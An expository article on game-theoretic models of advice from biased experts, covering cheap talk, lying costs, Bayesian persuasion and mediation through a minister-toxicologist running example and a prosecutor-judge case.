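# Strategic information transmission: models of advice from biased experts

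## The advice problem and the terms used to analyse it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Strategic information transmission is the part of it that deals with advice between people whose interests differ. One person knows something relevant to a decision that a second person must make. The first person wants a different decision from the one the second would choose if she knew the same facts. Economists and political scientists have modelled this situation since the early 1980s and applied the models to lobbyists, prosecutors, brokerage analysts and legislative committees. They mostly want to know how far the informed person can influence the decision when the decision-maker fully understands his aims.

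### A minister and an industry expert

A company asks for a licence to discharge treated waste water into a river. The environment minister should grant the licence if the discharge is safe and refuse it if it is harmful, and she considers the two possible mistakes equally bad. She has no laboratory to test the water, but the company's toxicologist has tested it and knows the answer. His employer profits from the licence whether or not the discharge is safe.

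The toxicologist is the *advisor* (most papers say "sender") and the minister is the *decision-maker* ("receiver"). The *state* is the fact that determines which action is best for the decision-maker, here whether the discharge is safe or harmful. The *message* is what the advisor says, and the *action* is what the decision-maker then does. The advisor's *bias* is the distance between the action he wants and the action that is best for the decision-maker in the same state. Here the advisor and the decision-maker want the same action if the discharge is safe and opposite actions if it is harmful.

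Her *prior* is the set of probabilities she gives to the states before hearing any advice, and her *posterior* is the set she holds afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a state after a message is the state's prior probability multiplied by the chance that the advisor would send that message in that state, divided by the overall chance of hearing the message.

Suppose the minister's prior is 0.4 that the discharge is safe. With no advice she refuses the licence, and she is right 60 percent of the time. Now suppose she knows that toxicologists in this position always say "safe" when the discharge is safe, and that when it is harmful, half of them admit it and half say "safe" anyway. She will then hear "safe" with probability 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which raises her posterior that the discharge is safe to 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. That is enough for her to grant the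 licence, although she knows that three in seven of these assurances are false. If she hears "harmful", her posterior that the discharge is safe is zero.

The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each arises, is 0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) prove in *Bayesian Persuasion* that posteriors must always average out to the prior, and that Bayesian rationality puts no other restriction on them. So if the minister knows the reporting rule, it cannot make her more confident on average, because any increase in her confidence on some occasions is offset by decreases on others.

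So far, we have taken the toxicologist's habits as given. Game theorists use the idea of an *equilibrium* to test whether he would keep to them. An equilibrium consists of a rule for the advisor (which message to send in each state) and a rule for the decision-maker (which action to take after each message), such that neither could do better by changing only their own rule. The decision-maker's posteriors must also follow from the rule the advisor actually uses. The half-honest habit is not an equilibrium if the toxicologist can say anything without penalty. If "safe" wins the licence and he cares only about the licence, he will say "safe" every time unless something else holds him to the habit.

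### What disciplines the advisor

Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, define *cheap talk* as plain conversation that is "unmediated, non-binding, and payoff-irrelevant". For example, a toxicologist tells the minister face to face that the water is fine, his words don't in themselves affect his payoff, and nobody can hold him to them. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its equilibria the advisor reveals, in effect, only which interval the state lies in. Green and Stokey (1980) presented a closely related model in a discussion paper, *A Two-Person Game of Information Transmission*, which did not appear in a journal until 2007. Their two players may disagree about how likely the states are as well as about what they want. Krishna and Morgan (2018), in *Cheap Talk*, summarise the literature's finding that a single biased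 expert can credibly pass on only noisy information, and that the noise grows with his bias.

The toxicologist may instead have *verifiable evidence*, such as laboratory records that he can withhold but cannot forge. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began the study of such evidence in separate papers in 1981, and Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats their approach and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum. With a large enough conflict of interest, an advisor limited to cheap talk conveys nothing, while an advisor with verifiable evidence reveals everything in the classic disclosure models.

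Kartik's model covers the intermediate case, in which the advisor can lie but at a cost. The cost might be a penalty after a random audit, the effort of falsifying the numbers, or discomfort at lying, which experimenters have found even when the lie carries no penalty. In the model, the cost rises with the size of the lie, and *k* sets how heavily it weighs on the advisor. At *k* = 0, the model is one of cheap talk. As *k* grows without limit, the advisor comes close to telling the truth. At values in between, he almost always overstates his case, and the decision-maker expects this and discounts his claims. Telling the plain truth would not help him, because she would discount that too.

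The remaining possibility is *commitment*. Before anyone has tested the water, the company publicly fixes a test procedure and binds itself to publish the result. Suppose the test passes every safe discharge and, being insensitive, also passes half of the harmful ones. This half-honest reporting could not be sustained as cheap talk, but it can be here because the company can no longer cheat by the time it might want to. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the general model, *Bayesian persuasion*, with the example of a prosecutor who designs an investigation to win convictions from a judge. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) compares it with the older families of models and attributes the difference to the advisor's greater power to commit. The advisor chooses how to generate information, the decision-maker sees that choice, and only then does the result come in.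 The decision-maker therefore knows exactly how the test favours the company, but the result may still persuade her.

The commitment does not have to be a legal contract. One of Kamenica's examples is a school that gives coarse grades. The school may know every student's ability exactly, but employers know its grading policy, and with a large student body it cannot quietly depart from that policy without shifting the distribution of grades.

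### Babbling, and degrees of influence

In cheap talk, if the minister will act on her prior whatever the toxicologist tells her, it makes no difference to him what he says. He may as well say "safe" every time or choose his message by tossing a coin. If he does, his messages carry no information about the water, so her posterior equals her prior after every message and she is right to ignore him. Each rule is a best reply to the other. This is a *babbling equilibrium*, and every standard cheap-talk game has one, even when the two parties want exactly the same thing. A model of cheap talk can therefore set an upper limit on how much information gets through, but the existence of an informative equilibrium doesn't guarantee that people will play it.

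The argument depends on the toxicologist being able to say anything without penalty. Suppose again that the minister ignores him, but that he now faces even a small penalty for lying. He then does best by telling the truth, so his reports become accurate and ignoring them becomes a mistake. Babbling also fails when the toxicologist can prove what he says. If his records show that the water is safe, he will show them to the minister, and a rational minister cannot keep her prior after reading them.

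Short of babbling, advice can matter to different degrees, and Joel Sobel has drawn a useful distinction here. Communication is *informative* if it changes the decision-maker's beliefs, *influential* if it changes her action, and *payoff-relevant* if it changes what the parties can expect to get. The minister's case separates them if the share of harmful discharges that the toxicologist passes off as safe is allowed to vary, with some commitment holding him to each share:

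| Harmful discharges reported as "safe" | Posterior after "safe" | Minister's action after "safe" | Licences granted | Minister is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.43 | refuse | none | 60 percent |
| Two-thirds | 0.50 | indifferent; suppose she grants | 80 percent | 60 percent |
| Half | 0.57 | grant | 70 percent | 70 percent |

At 90 percent, the reports carry information, since "safe" raises the minister's probability of safety from 0.40 to 0.43 and "harmful" lowers it to zero, but she refuses the licence either way. The two-thirds case shows that an advisor can have a lot of influence over someone who gains nothing from his advice. The company goes from no licences to licences in four cases out of five, but the minister makes exactly as many mistakes as she would have made alone.

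### Why listening does not hurt on average

The advice does not make her worse off either, and this holds for any decision-maker whose prior is correct and who correctly understands the advisor's reporting rule. After any message, she can still take her default, the action she would have taken with no advice. If she takes another action, it is because that action does at least as well as the default on average across the states that could have produced the message, weighted by how likely each now is. These weights are right because her prior and her understanding of the rule are right. She therefore does no worse on average than the default after each message, and so no worse across all the messages she might hear.

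In symbols, let *m* be the message, θ the state, *u* her payoff, *a*(*m*) her best action after *m*, and *a*₀ the default. For every message,

E[*u*(*a*(*m*), θ) | *m*] ≥ E[*u*(*a*₀, θ) | *m*],

and averaging both sides over *m* gives E[*u*(*a*(*m*), θ)] ≥ E[*u*(*a*₀, θ)]. The inequality is strict as soon as some message that she hears with positive probability makes another action strictly better than the default.

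The proof does not require the advisor to be honest or to wish the minister well, but its guarantee holds only on average. In the half-honest case, she licenses a harmful discharge three times in ten, which she would never have done alone. She is still better off on average because four times in ten she licenses a safe discharge that she would otherwise have refused.

The result is older than the theory of advice. Philosophers usually credit it to I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in Hosiasson's 1931 paper and adds that Frank Ramsey had also anticipated it, in a note he never published. Economists are more likely to cite the statistician David Blackwell, whose 1951 theorem ranks sources of information by their value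 to every possible decision-maker.

The minister's gain from following the advice depends on two conditions. The first is that her prior is correct. If only 20 percent of such discharges are safe but she believes 40 percent are, acting on the half-honest reports makes her right 60 percent of the time, whereas refusing every application would make her right 80 percent of the time. The second is that she understands the advisor's rule. If her prior is correct but the toxicologist passes off 90 percent of harmful discharges as safe while she thinks he passes off half, she is right only 46 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if she ignored him. In both cases she expects to gain from the advice and cannot detect the error from her own calculations.

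The decision-maker is also assumed to update by Bayes' rule, maximise her expected payoff, and pay nothing to listen. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows why the updating assumption matters. It considers a broad class of rules that distort the Bayesian posterior in the same way whatever the source of information. Within that class, Bayes' rule is the only one under which better information never hurts and sometimes helps. This guarantee can also fail if the decision-maker knows the advisor's rule only roughly. In *Value of Partial Information*, Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) study decision-makers who have incomplete knowledge of how their signals arise, and find that information can have negative value for them, depending on their attitude to that uncertainty.

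The guarantee only compares listening to the advisor with ignoring the advisor, while the advisor's rule stays fixed. It does not imply that having a better-informed advisor is better, a question Green and Stokey took up from the start.

### The running example

Many decisions, unlike licensing, involve choosing an amount. Suppose the minister is setting a limit on the discharge, on a scale from 0 to 1. The state θ is the limit that is best for her, and her prior is uniform between 0 and 1. If she sets the limit at *a*, her loss is the squared error (*a* − θ)². The toxicologist knows θ and wants a limit higher by *b* = 0.1, so his loss is (*a* − θ − 0.1)². Crawford and Sobel used this specification, with a general *b*, as their worked example, and it has been the field's standard test case since.

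With squared errors, the minister's best action is the average of the states she still thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. Without advice she chooses 1/2, and her expected loss is the average of (θ − 1/2)² over the whole scale, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she learns only that θ lies in some interval of width *w*, she chooses the midpoint and her expected loss is *w*²/12. If she knew the state exactly, her loss would be zero. Her expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1/12, therefore measures how well any arrangement for getting advice works.

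If the decision-maker responds correctly to what she hears, her errors average to zero and the advisor's expected loss is always hers plus *b*² (0.01), so his score needs no separate treatment. With no advice, his expected loss is 0.093. Before he learns the state, then, the toxicologist also hopes that as much information as possible will get through, and his difficulty starts once he learns it.

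Suppose the toxicologist has learned only which half of the scale θ lies in. If it is the lower half, θ averages 0.25 and he would like a limit of about 0.35. Telling the truth gets him a limit of 0.25 and lying gets him 0.75, so he tells the truth. In the upper half he has even less reason to lie. The minister can therefore believe him, and her loss falls to 1/48, or 0.021. But a toxicologist who knows θ exactly cannot make the same report credibly. At θ = 0.45 he wants a limit of 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so he will claim that θ is in the upper half. He will do the same for every θ between 0.4 and 0.5. A minister who knows this will set a lower limit when she hears "upper half", which changes the states in which he wants to say it.

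## Cheap talk from an advisor whose bias is known

A toxicologist who knows θ exactly could tell the minister the number. If she took his reports at face value, he would add 0.1 to each, because that gets him the limit he wants. If she expected this and subtracted 0.1, he would add 0.2. Whatever discount she applies, he wants to exaggerate by 0.1 more, so his exaggeration and her discount never stabilize.

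Agreeing on a different code would not help them. In a fully honest equilibrium, each state has its own message, and the minister responds by setting a limit equal to that state. But a toxicologist who observes θ wants a limit of θ + 0.1, and he can get it by sending the message for θ + 0.1 instead. The same deviation works for any positive bias, so full honesty cannot be an equilibrium when the toxicologist is biased.

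Full honesty fails because the advisor can shade the truth slightly. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) works through a case with only four possible states: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, an advisor in state 0 gains by claiming 1/4, since the resulting action is 1/16 away from the one he wants instead of 3/16. With a bias of 0.1 he would tell the truth, because claiming 1/4 would overshoot the action he wants by 0.15, while the truth falls short by only 0.1. If the states were close enough together, he would again gain from a small lie.

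### Why the messages sort the states into intervals

Suppose the toxicologist can bring about two limits, *a* and a higher one, *a*′. He prefers whichever is closer to θ + *b*, so he chooses *a*′ when θ + *b* is above their midpoint and *a* when it is below. He is indifferent at one state, θ*, and every state that leads to *a* lies below it. The states that lead to any given limit therefore form an interval.

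The limits must also be at least 2*b* apart. The minister sets *a* at the average of the states that lead to it, so *a* is no higher than θ*. The midpoint between *a* and *a*′ is θ* + *b*, so it is at least *b* above *a*, and *a*′ is at least 2*b* above *a*. With *b* = 0.1, no more than six limits could fit on the scale from 0 to 1, however many different messages the toxicologist could send. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form for a broad class of preferences, not just for squared errors.

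The exact boundaries come from the same indifference condition. Call them θ₀ = 0, θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θ_N = 1. After hearing which interval θ is in, the minister chooses its midpoint. An advisor sitting exactly on the boundary θᵢ must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side:

θᵢ + *b* = ½ [ (θᵢ₋₁ + θᵢ)/2 + (θᵢ + θᵢ₊₁)/2 ].

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ = (θᵢ − θᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*.

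Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. The toxicologist is always biased upwards, so the minister can believe a high report only if it is vague enough that its midpoint is above what a borderline advisor would want. Low reports can be more precise because the toxicologist has little reason to fake them.

If the lowest interval has width *w*, the *N* widths add up to *Nw* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), and this sum must equal 1. Since *w* has to be positive, an equilibrium with *N* intervals exists only if

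2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

This allows up to seven intervals at *b* = 0.01 and up to three at *b* = 0.05. Once *b* reaches 1/4, a quarter of the scale, even two intervals are impossible and only babbling is left, although the two parties still agree that higher states call for higher limits.

The inequality also shows that if *N* intervals are possible, so is every smaller number. The same is true in Crawford and Sobel's general model, but their proof of it contained an error that went uncorrected in the journal for almost forty years. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) gives a counterexample to the faulty steps and a correct proof of the theorem.

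### What the bias costs in the running example

With *b* = 0.1, three intervals are impossible because 2 × 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 1.2, which exceeds 1, so the maximum is two. Their widths must differ by 0.4 and add up to 1, so they are 0.3 and 0.7. The cut falls at 0.3, and the minister sets a limit of 0.15 after a low report and 0.65 after a high one. At θ = 0.3 the toxicologist wants 0.4, halfway between the two limits.

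An interval of width *w* arises with probability *w* and brings a loss of *w*²/12, so the minister's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. For a general bias and number of intervals, the widths are 1/*N* plus deviations that are symmetric around zero. Adding up their cubes gives

expected loss = 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss she would have with *N* equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss from the intervals being unequal. Here the terms are 0.021 and 0.010. Her loss is also 0.021 with the toxicologist who knew only which half of the scale θ lies in. She would do better with him because he has fewer opportunities to lie.

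The toxicologist's expected loss is hers plus *b*², or 0.041. If he could bind himself to complete honesty, her loss would be zero and his would be 0.01, so each would gain 0.031. His lack of credibility therefore hurts him too, even though he deceives nobody in equilibrium. But he would sometimes regret the promise once he knew the state. The two-interval equilibrium gives him exactly the limit he wants at θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.55, and in about a third of all states (below 0.15, or between 0.45 and 0.65) it gives him a limit closer to the one he wants than honesty would. He does much worse at the top of the scale, where he wants 1.1 and gets 0.65 when θ is 1.

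He also gains nothing on average from biasing his advice upwards. The minister's limit is 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, an average of 0.5, which is what she would have chosen with no advice. He would like the average to be 0.6. Since posteriors average to the prior, no advisor can shift the average action of a decision-maker who understands him, as long as her action is the mean of her posterior. His bias only makes her decisions less precise. In the licensing case, her action jumps at a threshold instead, so a committed advisor could win more licences.

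### Which equilibrium to expect

At *b* = 0.1 both the two-interval equilibrium and babbling are possible, and the minister's loss under babbling is 0.083. Applied work usually assumes the equilibrium with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further conditions, both parties prefer this equilibrium before the advisor learns the state, and the decision-maker does better in it as the advisor's preferences move closer to hers.

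Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not think that this settles the matter, because the equilibrium an advisor prefers depends on the state. At θ = 0.4 the toxicologist wants a limit of 0.5, which he gets under babbling, while the informative equilibrium gives him 0.65. They add that the usual name, "most informative equilibrium", is misleading. At *b* = 0.05 the two-interval equilibrium has a cut at 0.40 and the three-interval one has cuts at 0.13 and 0.47, so a minister who learns in the three-interval equilibrium that θ is between 0.13 and 0.47 does not know whether it is above or below 0.40.

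Game theorists often discard implausible equilibria by restricting what a listener may infer from an unexpected message. This does not work for cheap talk, because a babbling advisor can choose at random among all the available messages, leaving none unexpected. Joseph Farrell proposed a stricter test in 1993, but it rejects too much. In the uniform example, no equilibrium passes when there is more than one.

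Chen and colleagues propose a condition called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium meets it if an advisor in the lowest state would not rather reveal that state, supposing he could. A toxicologist at θ = 0 wants a limit of 0.1. Under babbling he gets 0.5, but if the minister knew the truth she would choose 0, which is closer to what he wants. He would therefore rather reveal the state, so babbling fails the condition. The two-interval equilibrium meets it because it gives him 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is.

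In the uniform model, the condition always selects the largest *N*. An advisor at θ = 0 gets *w*/2 and prefers it to 0 if *w* is at most 4*b*. If *w* is larger than 4*b*, another interval fits at the bottom of the scale, so the equilibrium did not have the maximum number of intervals.

The condition needs some justification, since the toxicologist cannot prove that he is in the lowest state. Chen and colleagues justify it by changing the game slightly. In one version, there is a small chance that the advisor is honest and a small chance that the decision-maker is credulous. In another, lying carries a small cost. As these disturbances shrink to zero, equilibria can converge only to ones that satisfy the condition, provided that higher states go with higher messages and higher messages with higher actions. Wolitzky points out that nobody has established what either the disturbances or this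 ordering requirement would achieve without the other. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, also restrict players to monotonic strategies of this kind. Under a standard regularity condition, they find that only one equilibrium survives when players repeatedly rule out dominated strategies, and that players who keep adjusting to each other's last move converge on it.

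The case for the informative equilibrium therefore depends on a shared language in which a higher claim means a higher state. People who talk about river water share such a language. Without such a convention, these arguments give little reason to rule out babbling.

### Comparative statements

A bias of a quarter of the scale is enough to prevent the toxicologist from credibly communicating anything, and many advisors are more biased than that. A salesman, for example, may want the sale regardless of the product's quality. If there is only one product and quality has only one dimension, nothing he says is credible, because he would always send whichever message sells best.

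A seller can give credible advice when he has two products to compare. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a buyer will take at most one of two goods. The values to her of each good and of buying nothing are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and only she knows the value of buying nothing. The seller earns 1 from selling either good, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. She can believe him because praising one good means talking down the other. The better good is worth 2/3 on average, so his advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. It also raises her expected payoff from 0.63 to 0.72.

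Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, prove that such statements exist far more generally, even for an advisor who cares much more about one dimension than another. Their opening example is a news network with private information about two political scandals, A and B. The network wants its audience to think both are serious, but cares four times as much about A. The statement "A is worse than B" would be uninformative, because the network would make it whether or not it was true.

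The remedy is to change the standard of comparison. The seriousness of the two scandals can be plotted as a point in a square, with a line drawn through the centre. The network reports only which side of the line the point lies on. As the line rotates through half a circle, the audience's two possible pairs of estimates change continuously, and by the end they have swapped. The network therefore prefers one message at the start and the other at the end, so at some angle in between it must be indifferent.

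If the seriousness of each scandal is uniform between 0 and 1, the two choices balance when the network plays up B whenever B's distance above the average exceeds about 0.36 times A's. Playing up A then raises the audience's estimate for A only from 0.50 to 0.56, because the audience knows the network would like to push A and discounts the story. It also cuts the estimate for B to 0.26. Playing up B raises B to 0.74 and lowers A to 0.44. Since A counts four times as much, the two outcomes are worth the same to the network.

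Repeating the construction inside each region produces finer reports. If the advisor's payoff is linear in the estimates, he can reveal almost everything about *N* − 1 of *N* dimensions. If he prefers a very high estimate on one dimension to middling estimates on all of them (quasiconvex preferences), he gains from communicating in every state, as the seller of two goods does. If he has the opposite preference, he would do better to stay silent. A single decision-maker always gains from the advice, but a group may not. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model of a jury, a defence lawyer's comparative statements can leave the voters worse off, because each voter is affected by how the others react.

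### Advisors who want the same thing in every state

Chakraborty and Harbaugh's theorem assumes that the advisor's preferences are *state-independent*, meaning that he ranks the decision-maker's possible responses the same way whatever the facts are. Every message he uses must then give him the same payoff, because he would never send a message that gave him less than another. In 2020, Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid worked out the highest payoff such an advisor can get.

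Wolitzky illustrates their result with two equally likely states and a choice between doing nothing, project 1 and project 2. Project 1 is right in state 1 and project 2 in state 2. The client adopts a project only if she is at least 75 percent sure it is right. In either state, the advisor gets a payoff of 1 if she adopts project 1 and a payoff of 2 if she adopts project 2. Without communication, she does nothing and he earns nothing.

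Suppose the advisor always recommends project 2 in state 2, and in state 1 recommends project 2 a third of the time and project 1 otherwise. When he recommends project 1, the client knows the state is 1 and adopts the project, so he earns 1. When he recommends project 2, she is exactly 75 percent sure that the state is 2, which leaves her indifferent about adopting it. If she adopts it half the time, he again earns 1 on average. He therefore has no reason to depart from the rule, and cheap talk has raised his payoff from 0 to 1. If he could commit to the same rule, she could accept every recommendation of project 2, and he would earn 5/3 on average.

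In general, the advisor's best payoff is the highest level *s* for which some set of posteriors averages to the prior and each gives him at least *s*. In the licensing case this level is zero. The minister's prior is below her threshold, so at least one message must leave her posterior below it too, and she refuses after that message. An advisor who wants only a single outcome gets nothing from cheap talk unless the decision-maker was already inclined to grant it.

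Wolitzky also raises a doubt about all these equilibria, which require the advisor to choose his words according to facts that make no difference to him. Even a slight private leaning towards one response would seem likely to decide his message, which would then carry no information about the state. The general question remains open, but Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that their equilibria survive some departures from the assumption. For example, communication remains possible when the advisor has one of a few possible sets of preferences and there are more dimensions than sets.

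### Issues that spill over

Having several dimensions helps less when the advisor's wishes do depend on the state. Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin argued in 2007 that the two parties may then be unable to communicate even about the issues they agree on. Lipnowski and Ravid (2026), in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, summarise the objection as being that spillovers from one issue to another can block such talk when there is a single advisor. Suppose that the toxicologist and the minister agree on how often to inspect the plant but disagree about the discharge limit, and that the plants most in need of inspection also need the lowest limits. An honest report about inspections then lowers the limit as well, so the toxicologist will slant it. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's advisor avoids this problem even if the dimensions are correlated, because his ranking of the audience's estimates never changes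 with the facts.

In Lipnowski and Ravid's new model, spillovers occur even without bias in the usual sense. The advisor and decision-maker agree on the ideal action in every state and differ only in which errors they mind most. The decision-maker has limited attention, so can follow advice on only a few issues, though an issue may be any combination of the underlying quantities.

In their example, a firm's owner sets development budgets for two products and has time to take in only one figure from her manager. She cares mainly about product 1, while he cares more about getting the total right than about the split. If she used his figure to set the budget for product 1 alone, he would inflate it whenever product 2 needed more money, to bring the total closer to its ideal level, so she cannot get an honest figure for product 1. If the two ideal budgets are independent with the same distribution,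 he can credibly report only their total or their difference. In general, the issues that the advisor and decision-maker discuss must be statistically unrelated to the ones they leave out, and the advisor must care about the two groups separately. The decision-maker's own priorities do not affect which issues qualify.

Whether she should hire a manager who shares her priorities depends on which equilibrium they end up in. Suppose she puts a weight of 98 on product 1 and 2 on product 2. The manager who thinks in totals and differences is worth 50 to her whichever figure he reports. A like-minded manager is worth 98 in the equilibrium where they discuss product 1, but only 2 in the one where they discuss product 2. If she fears the worse equilibrium, she prefers the manager with different priorities.

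The result depends partly on how Lipnowski and Ravid restrict the decision-maker. They assume that she responds to every figure in proportion and uses all her capacity to listen, which rules out babbling. She also decides how to interpret the advisor before he speaks, so he cannot tell her that another issue has become urgent.

### Noise, conversation and mediators

In the one-dimensional case with *b* = 0.1, the minister can still improve on a loss of 0.031, for example by making the post slightly unreliable. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) studies messages that sometimes get lost. Suppose that one letter in 126 is lost. The toxicologist writes nothing if θ is below 0.04, sends one letter if it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and sends a different letter if it is higher. When nothing arrives, the minister cannot tell whether θ is very low or a letter was lost, so she sets a limit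 of 0.10, well above the 0.02 she would choose if she were sure he had stayed silent. This makes silence attractive to the toxicologist when θ is low, because he wants a limit a little higher than the truth warrants. The minister sets a limit of 0.18 if she receives the first letter and 0.66 if she receives the second.

The lost letters thus make a third interval possible. Blume and colleagues separate the benefit of this interval from the harm done by the noise. If the toxicologist divided the scale in this way and every letter arrived, her loss would be 0.0280. The lost letters, and her uncertainty about whether one has gone missing, raise it to 0.0300, which is still below the 0.0308 of plain talk. A small amount of noise helps at almost every bias below 1/2, including biases between 1/4 and 1/2, where plain talk conveys nothing.

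A longer conversation can give the minister the same expected loss, 0.0300. Wolitzky presents an equilibrium that Krishna and Morgan devised in 2004. The toxicologist first says whether θ is above 0.2. If it is, he and the minister draw lots. With probability 5/9 he also says whether θ is above 0.4, and with probability 4/9 the conversation ends and the minister sets a limit of 0.6. At θ = 0.2 the toxicologist wants a limit of 0.3. Saying "below" gets him 0.1 for certain, while saying "above" gets him either exactly 0.3 or 0.6, which is far too high. At these odds he is indifferent, and in any lower state he prefers the safe low report.

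They can make the draw without a coin that both trust. Each names a number from 0 to 8 at the same moment, and they continue talking if the sum leaves a remainder below 5 when divided by 9. As long as one of them picks at random, the other cannot influence the result. If the draw goes against them, they must stop talking, even though both would then expect to gain from another attempt. The risk that keeps the toxicologist honest would shrink if he foresaw a second chance.

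Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, find the lowest loss that any such scheme can achieve for the minister. They consider a neutral mediator who hears the toxicologist in private and makes a recommendation that the minister is free to reject. For biases up to 1/2, neither a mediator nor a conversation of any finite length can bring the minister's loss below *b*(1 − *b*)/3. At *b* = 0.1 this bound is 0.03, which the lost letters and the drawing of lots both reach, so both are optimal.

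| Bias | Intervals in plain talk | Loss with plain talk | Loss with the best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

Mediation improves only slightly on plain talk when the advisor is mildly biased. The improvement is largest around *b* = 1/4, where plain talk has just stopped conveying information and a mediator can still remove a quarter of the minister's loss. Back-and-forth conversation does as well as the best mediator when the bias is below 1/8, but Goltsman and colleagues prove that it does worse between 1/8 and 1/2. Delegation beats mediation when the bias is below 1/2, but above that nothing helps, including delegation.

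The best mediator has to add noise. A mediator who only passed on the toxicologist's report, or a summary of it, would be useless, because the toxicologist could have sent the same message himself. Under one optimal rule, she ignores his report with a fixed probability and recommends a limit equal to *b*. She has to follow this rule even when breaking it would help the minister. If she hears that θ is 0.9, for example, passing the figure on would help the minister, but the toxicologist would not have given her the true figure if he had expected her to do that.

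## Advisors who can commit to how they report: Bayesian persuasion

An advisor who can commit to a reporting rule, as the best mediator does, doesn't need a mediator. In the running example, he would choose complete honesty, which is the best rule for both him and the minister.

Commitment does not always help the decision-maker so much. In the example Kamenica and Gentzkow used to introduce Bayesian persuasion, it helps the advisor a great deal but leaves the decision-maker no better off.

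### The prosecutor and the judge

A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She and the prosecutor share a prior of 0.3 that he is guilty. She considers the two possible mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent; suppose for now that she convicts.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome.

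If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody. If he orders an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts the 30 percent who are guilty. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent. The judge knows this, so when she sees an incriminating result, she puts the probability of guilt at one half and convicts. She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

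The judge is right about 70 defendants, the 30 guilty ones she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits. Without any investigation she would have acquitted all 100 and also been right 70 times, so the prosecutor's investigation raises convictions from 0 to 60 without making her more accurate. A conclusive investigation would have made her right every time.

He cannot do better than this. If he incriminated more innocent defendants, the probability of guilt after an incriminating result would fall below one half and the judge would acquit everyone. If he cleared any guilty defendants, he would lose those convictions and also make his incriminating results less convincing. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this solution hold widely. When the decision-maker takes the action the advisor likes least, she is certain it is right. When she takes an action he likes better, she is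 usually only just willing to take it.

By giving up a few convictions, the prosecutor can avoid depending on the judge's goodwill when she is indifferent. If he incriminates 42 percent of the innocent instead of 43, the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is 0.505, so she strictly prefers to convict, and he still wins 59.4 percent of cases. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) prove in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that with finitely many states and actions, the advisor can always protect himself this way if each action the decision-maker might take is the single best one at some belief.

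They also show what can happen otherwise. Suppose the judge can sentence a guilty defendant to life imprisonment or death and considers the two equally just, so no evidence will make her prefer one to the other. The prosecutor, however, would rather see an acquittal than an execution. If he expects her to choose death, he does best to present no evidence.

### Solving the problem with a graph

The judge's posteriors average to her prior, as they must: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Because this is the only restriction that Bayes' rule places on them, the prosecutor does not have to search through every conceivable investigation. He can pick any set of posteriors that averages to 0.3 and then work out which investigation produces it. The chance of a given result in a given state is

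(posterior of that state after the result) × (overall chance of the result) / (prior of that state).

For an incriminating result when the defendant is innocent, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7.

We can find the best posteriors by plotting the prosecutor's expected payoff against the judge's probability of guilt. The graph is a single step, at 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and at 1 from there on. An investigation with two possible results produces two posteriors, each corresponding to a point on the graph. Since the posteriors average to the prior, the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height, directly above the prior, of the straight line joining the two points. The best line runs from the point for certain innocence to the top of the step at 0.5. Its height at the prior is twice the prior, or 0.6.

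Doing this for every prior traces a curve like a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this curve the concave closure, and the method is known as *concavification*. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had already used it to study repeated games. The advisor gains from persuasion at every prior where the curve lies above the graph. For the prosecutor, this is every prior between 0 and 0.5.

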